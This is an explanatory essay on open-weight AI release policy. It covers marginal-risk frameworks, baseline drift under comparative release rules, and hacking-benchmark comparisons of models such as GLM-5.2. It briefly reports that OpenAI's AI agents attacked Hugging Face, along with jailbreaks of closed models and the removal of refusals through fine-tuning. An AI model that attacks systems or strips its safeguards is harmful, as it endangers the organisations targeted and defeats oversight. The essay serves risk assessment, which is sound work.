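Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report covered tampering tests, and none described training the model to resist tampering.

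Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without publishing them. But outsiders can't use unpublished tests to judge a release. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

It is unclear whether any release in 2026 has changed this. The August 2026 version of Casper and colleagues' paper still describes gpt-oss as the only example, but their survey covers language models released between January and October 2025. That description is therefore good evidence about 2025 but weaker evidence about later models.

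The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". It discusses them under full-access audits, in which auditors can change the model as well as query it. The institute's researchers rate these audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, though they describe their ratings as best guesses.

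OpenAI ran the fine-tuning tests itself, while METR reviewed descriptions of the method and examples of a different model's answers. This was less thorough than a full-access audit, which would have let outsiders try their own attacks on gpt-oss before the release.

The lack of published tests also makes later comparative claims harder to support. To compare its model fairly with existing ones, a developer has to fine-tune all of them, which Wallace and colleagues said they did not have the capacity to do. If each developer published worst-case results for its own model on a shared set of tests, later developers could compare their results directly with those.

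## Rules that accept a release as no worse than what exists

OpenAI defended a single release by comparing the model with existing ones. As a general rule, the same argument would let any developer publish a model's weights if doing so adds little or nothing to the risk from what attackers already have. Researchers call this added risk marginal risk. The rule has to work for many developers over many years, and each model released under it becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

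### Six steps for estimating added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other stated point of comparison. Without a comparison, it is easy to blame a model for harm that would have happened anyway. For example, banning an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens would prevent little harm, because many websites also give such information.

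A ban would also lose some of the benefits of open models, of which Kapoor and colleagues list five. More people can decide what a model should and shouldn't do, companies can adapt the model without sending private data to a supplier, and scientists can study its internals and repeat earlier experiments. Outsiders can check the developer's claims, and fewer products depend on the same few suppliers. The authors qualify several of these benefits, noting, for example, that some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

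They propose six steps for estimating the added risk, and try them on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, groups or states automate the search for flaws | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
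| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Defenders run the same tools and reward people who report flaws | Websites take images down, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users fine-tune open models to depict a particular person; several real cases |
| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | AI helps defenders too, and they know their own systems better | Stopping the models is hard; acting against specialised versions and the images is easier |
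| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| **Added risk in early 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

The same kind of model can therefore pass for one misuse and fail for another. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They note that an incomplete study may still be right but can't by itself show that open models add risk. By the same logic, an incomplete study can't by itself show that open models add no risk.

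Steps 2 and 3 use a world without any open models as the baseline. Developers who make the comparative claim usually compare a release with the open models already in circulation. The two baselines can give opposite answers. If ten open models have together made some crime much easier, an eleventh of equal ability adds no risk compared with the other ten, although open models as a group have added a great deal compared with a world without them. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines as long as the analyst states them.

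They also warn that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and it covers only risks people have already identified.

### Baselines and re-testing in a 2026 framework

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn the idea into a procedure for developers. Some work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and others at Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM series of open models and would itself be subject to the rules.

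They tell developers to compare a new open model with existing tools and proprietary models. If the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, they consider the added risk minimal. How the model compares with the best closed models then determines how much scrutiny it should get:

- **Above them:** the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
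- **Level with them:** standard tests and shared safety guidance.
- **Well below them:** simplified tests and self-governance by the industry.

As the best closed models improve, a model of fixed ability moves down this scale and qualifies for lighter testing, even though it is as dangerous as before. A model some way behind the closed ones may also be the most capable that anyone can download, in which case nobody has seen what the public does with a model that capable.

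Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones as well as comparing them with existing ones. A model in the green zone can be released in full, one in the yellow zone gets a staged or restricted release, and one that crosses a "red line" stays unreleased until its developer has evaluated it again. The red lines are outcomes in areas such as biological threats and hacking that are unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning. The threshold also depends on how well society can cope, so the same model might be acceptable in one year or country and not in another.

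A developer should test again after a material change to the training data, the post-training methods, the model's design, its ability to use tools and act as an agent, or the way the developer releases it. This list mostly covers changes the developer makes. It omits a rival's release and outsiders' improvement of the published weights, which matter just as much for a comparison.

### What law and company policy add

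The final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act, appeared in July 2025. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of open models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risk on a large scale, must evaluate those models, attack them in tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule partly fills the gap in the list of triggers, at least for companies that modify models openly, but an anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals is unlikely to report doing so.

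A new voluntary White House framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that company policies varied widely, with no common standard for deciding when to release weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one with minimal testing. Meta's safety framework did not commit it to publishing anything, and it released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against that framework. Mistral, a French developer of open models, had published only a policy for moderating inputs.

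A comparative rule makes this unevenness worse because it in effect lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose a careful developer withholds a model and a careless rival then publishes one just as dangerous. The rival's model is now part of the baseline, so the careful developer's model adds no risk beyond it and passes.

### How ten small increases add up

Even if every developer follows the rule, the baseline can rise. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 40 on a test of hazardous ability, and the rule lets a new model score up to 3 points higher than the most dangerous open model available at the time. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the last, every release passes, and the tenth model scores 60.

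In symbols, let *b*<sub>n</sub> be the highest score among open models after *n* releases, *s*<sub>n</sub> the score of the *n*th model, and δ the increase that the rule tolerates. A release passes if

$$s_n \leq b_{n-1} + \delta$$

and if each release adds *g* points, with *g* no greater than δ, the level after *n* releases is

$$b_n = b_0 + n g$$

Nothing in the rule limits *n*. The table shows what happens to the same ten models under two alternatives as well.

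| Rule | Which models pass | Highest score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Moving baseline:** at most 3 points above the best open model at the time | All ten | 60 |
| **Fixed baseline:** at most 3 points above the starting level of 40 | The one scoring 42 | 42 |
| **Moving baseline with a cap:** at most 3 points above the best open model, and at most 10 above the starting level | The five scoring 42 to 50 | 50 |

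The drift comes from the 3-point tolerance. With zero tolerance and perfect measurement, the level would never rise under a moving baseline, because no new model could score above the old ones. But real developers ask for some tolerance. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities, and a rule without tolerance would have forbidden a release on that finding.

A fixed baseline and a cap both stop the drift, but someone has to choose the limit. The only good way to justify a limit of 50 rather than 45 or 70 is to estimate how much harm people could do with a model at that score. An absolute claim needs the same evidence, and developers turned to comparison partly because that evidence is hard to get.

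Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend has shifted the threshold, but they suggest no cap and no interval between reviews.

### What defenders of comparison reply

One reply is that a fixed limit stops working once somebody ignores it. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that scores 60, stopping others from publishing models that score 55 prevents almost no harm and denies the public the benefits of those models. This is a good argument for allowing models that score below the highest-scoring one already available. It is a much weaker argument for allowing a model that scores 62, and it gives no reason to allow the first release at 60 if someone could have prevented it.

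Defenders also point out that society adapts, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defence in their six steps. Open models can help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In the invented example, a rise from 40 to 60 would be harmless only if defences improved as fast everywhere attackers might strike, including the places with the least money and staff.

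Closed models are not safe either, which weakens the case for treating them so differently from open ones. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned against assuming that a closed release is safe. Their warning should lower confidence in closed models' safeguards, but a jailbreak that the developer can fix still adds less to the baseline risk than model weights that anyone can keep.

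A fourth reply is that a limit fixed in 2026 would unfairly favour companies that had already published their models over later companies with similar models. A cap shared by all developers would be less unfair, although early releases would still leave less of it for later developers.

### What attackers could download in 2026

GLM-5.2 shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Z.ai released its weights on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged it probably the most capable open model at its release, both overall and in hacking. The table shows the percentage scores on two hacking tests.

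| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

On the puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open model, and 9 to 31 points below the closed models. With the invented tolerance of 3 points, it would have failed a comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro and easily passed one with the closed models. CAISI ran the closed models with the safeguards around them switched off, so their scores overstate what an ordinary attacker could get from them.

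Evaluators also express the difference as a lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but that figure covers other abilities too, so it isn't directly comparable.

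A lag of four to seven months supports one argument for openness, that withholding a model may delay the danger by only a few months if rivals will soon publish something equally capable. But the lag does not account for the safeguards on closed models, so an open model that only catches up with a closed one can still add risk, as with o3 and gpt-oss.

Even a two-week delay gives defenders time to fix some flaws, though the baseline rises permanently once the weights are released. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence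 that lets almost anyone use them. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, but don't say what test result would have stopped the release.

### A baseline that nobody has fully tested

The claim that a release is "no more dangerous than GLM-5.2" is only as reassuring as the evidence about GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported no results of its own for the model's hacking ability or safeguards, and published no safety framework for it. Most of the public evidence came from outside evaluators after the release, when nobody could withdraw the weights.

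SaferAI and CAISI reported different findings on refusals. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten attack-building tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference on hacking, since CAISI stated the purpose in its malicious requests but not in its attack-building tasks.

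When comparing open models, ability matters more than refusals, because attackers can remove refusals. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Its biology questions measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. A developer therefore can't use this evaluation as the baseline for claiming that a new model adds nothing to GLM-5.2's biological risk. It would have to do its own fine-tuning and testing of GLM-5.2.

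Even careful tests can miss small increases. The standard error of GLM-5.2's score on the puzzles is 2.9 points. If a second model has the same standard error and the two errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2.9^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 4.1$$

At the usual 95% level, a difference would have to be about 8 points to count as statistically significant, or somewhat less if the two models were compared puzzle by puzzle. A rule that accepts any release with "no significant increase" could still accept all ten of the 2-point steps in the invented example, even though its stated tolerance is zero. Under a stricter rule, the developer would have to show that the increase is below a stated size, so an imprecise test would make the release harder to justify.

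### Equal scores and unequal help

A new model can match the best existing one on a test and still give attackers something they lacked. Reflection AI released Beam in November 2026, when GLM-5.2 already belonged in the baseline. The company says Beam is competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2 and needs a quarter to a third of the computing that many models in its class use. That saving benefits honest users, but it also lets attackers make more attempts with the same computing.

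Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each succeed at some hacking task on 1% of attempts. A budget that buys 50 attempts with the older model gives about a 40% chance of at least one success. If the newer model costs a third as much to run, the same budget buys 150 attempts and the chance rises to about 78%. A test that gives each model one attempt per task would show no difference.

Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the most capable open models for their cost, though attackers can remove these refusals too. Beam will be a better-documented baseline than GLM-5.2 in at least one respect, because outside companies tested it before release, including the security firm Irregular, which assessed its hacking ability.

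Attackers can also use several models together. In a hypothetical two-stage attack, an existing model completes the first stage 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so it completes the whole attack 12% of the time. A new model completes the first stage 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time, so it also succeeds 12% of the time and looks no more dangerous than the existing model. But an attacker who uses the existing model for the first stage and the new model for the second succeeds 36% of the time, three times as often as with either model alone.

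GLM-5.2 has roughly this uneven profile. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved none of the long simulated attack challenges, but it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in before failing at a later step. A developer whose new model is good at the later steps should therefore test the two in combination. Testing every combination is impractical, so it makes sense to start with the existing models that do best at each stage.

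### How a release-day comparison ages

*CyberFactory* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that comparisons go out of date. It took Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, and trained it further on examples of security work. It then gave this model and several others an hour per task on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, as released | 29.6% |
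| GLM-5.2 | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 after further training | 58.1% |

As released, Qwen 3.5 scored almost 14 points below GLM-5.2, and a developer could have called it clearly no worse than what existed. After the extra training, it scored almost 15 points above GLM-5.2. Part of this reversal comes from unequal effort, because GLM-5.2 did not get the same training and might have improved just as much with it. But the most dangerous available model now scores higher than any of the original models in the table, which a comparison of the released versions would not have predicted.

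A developer can allow for this by fine-tuning its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and by leaving a margin for what outsiders may do later. In this case a margin of 3 points would have been far too small, since the training added 28.5. The developer could also repeat the comparison every few months with the best published modifications of its model. A bad result would come too late to recall the weights, but the developer could use it to set a larger margin for its next release.
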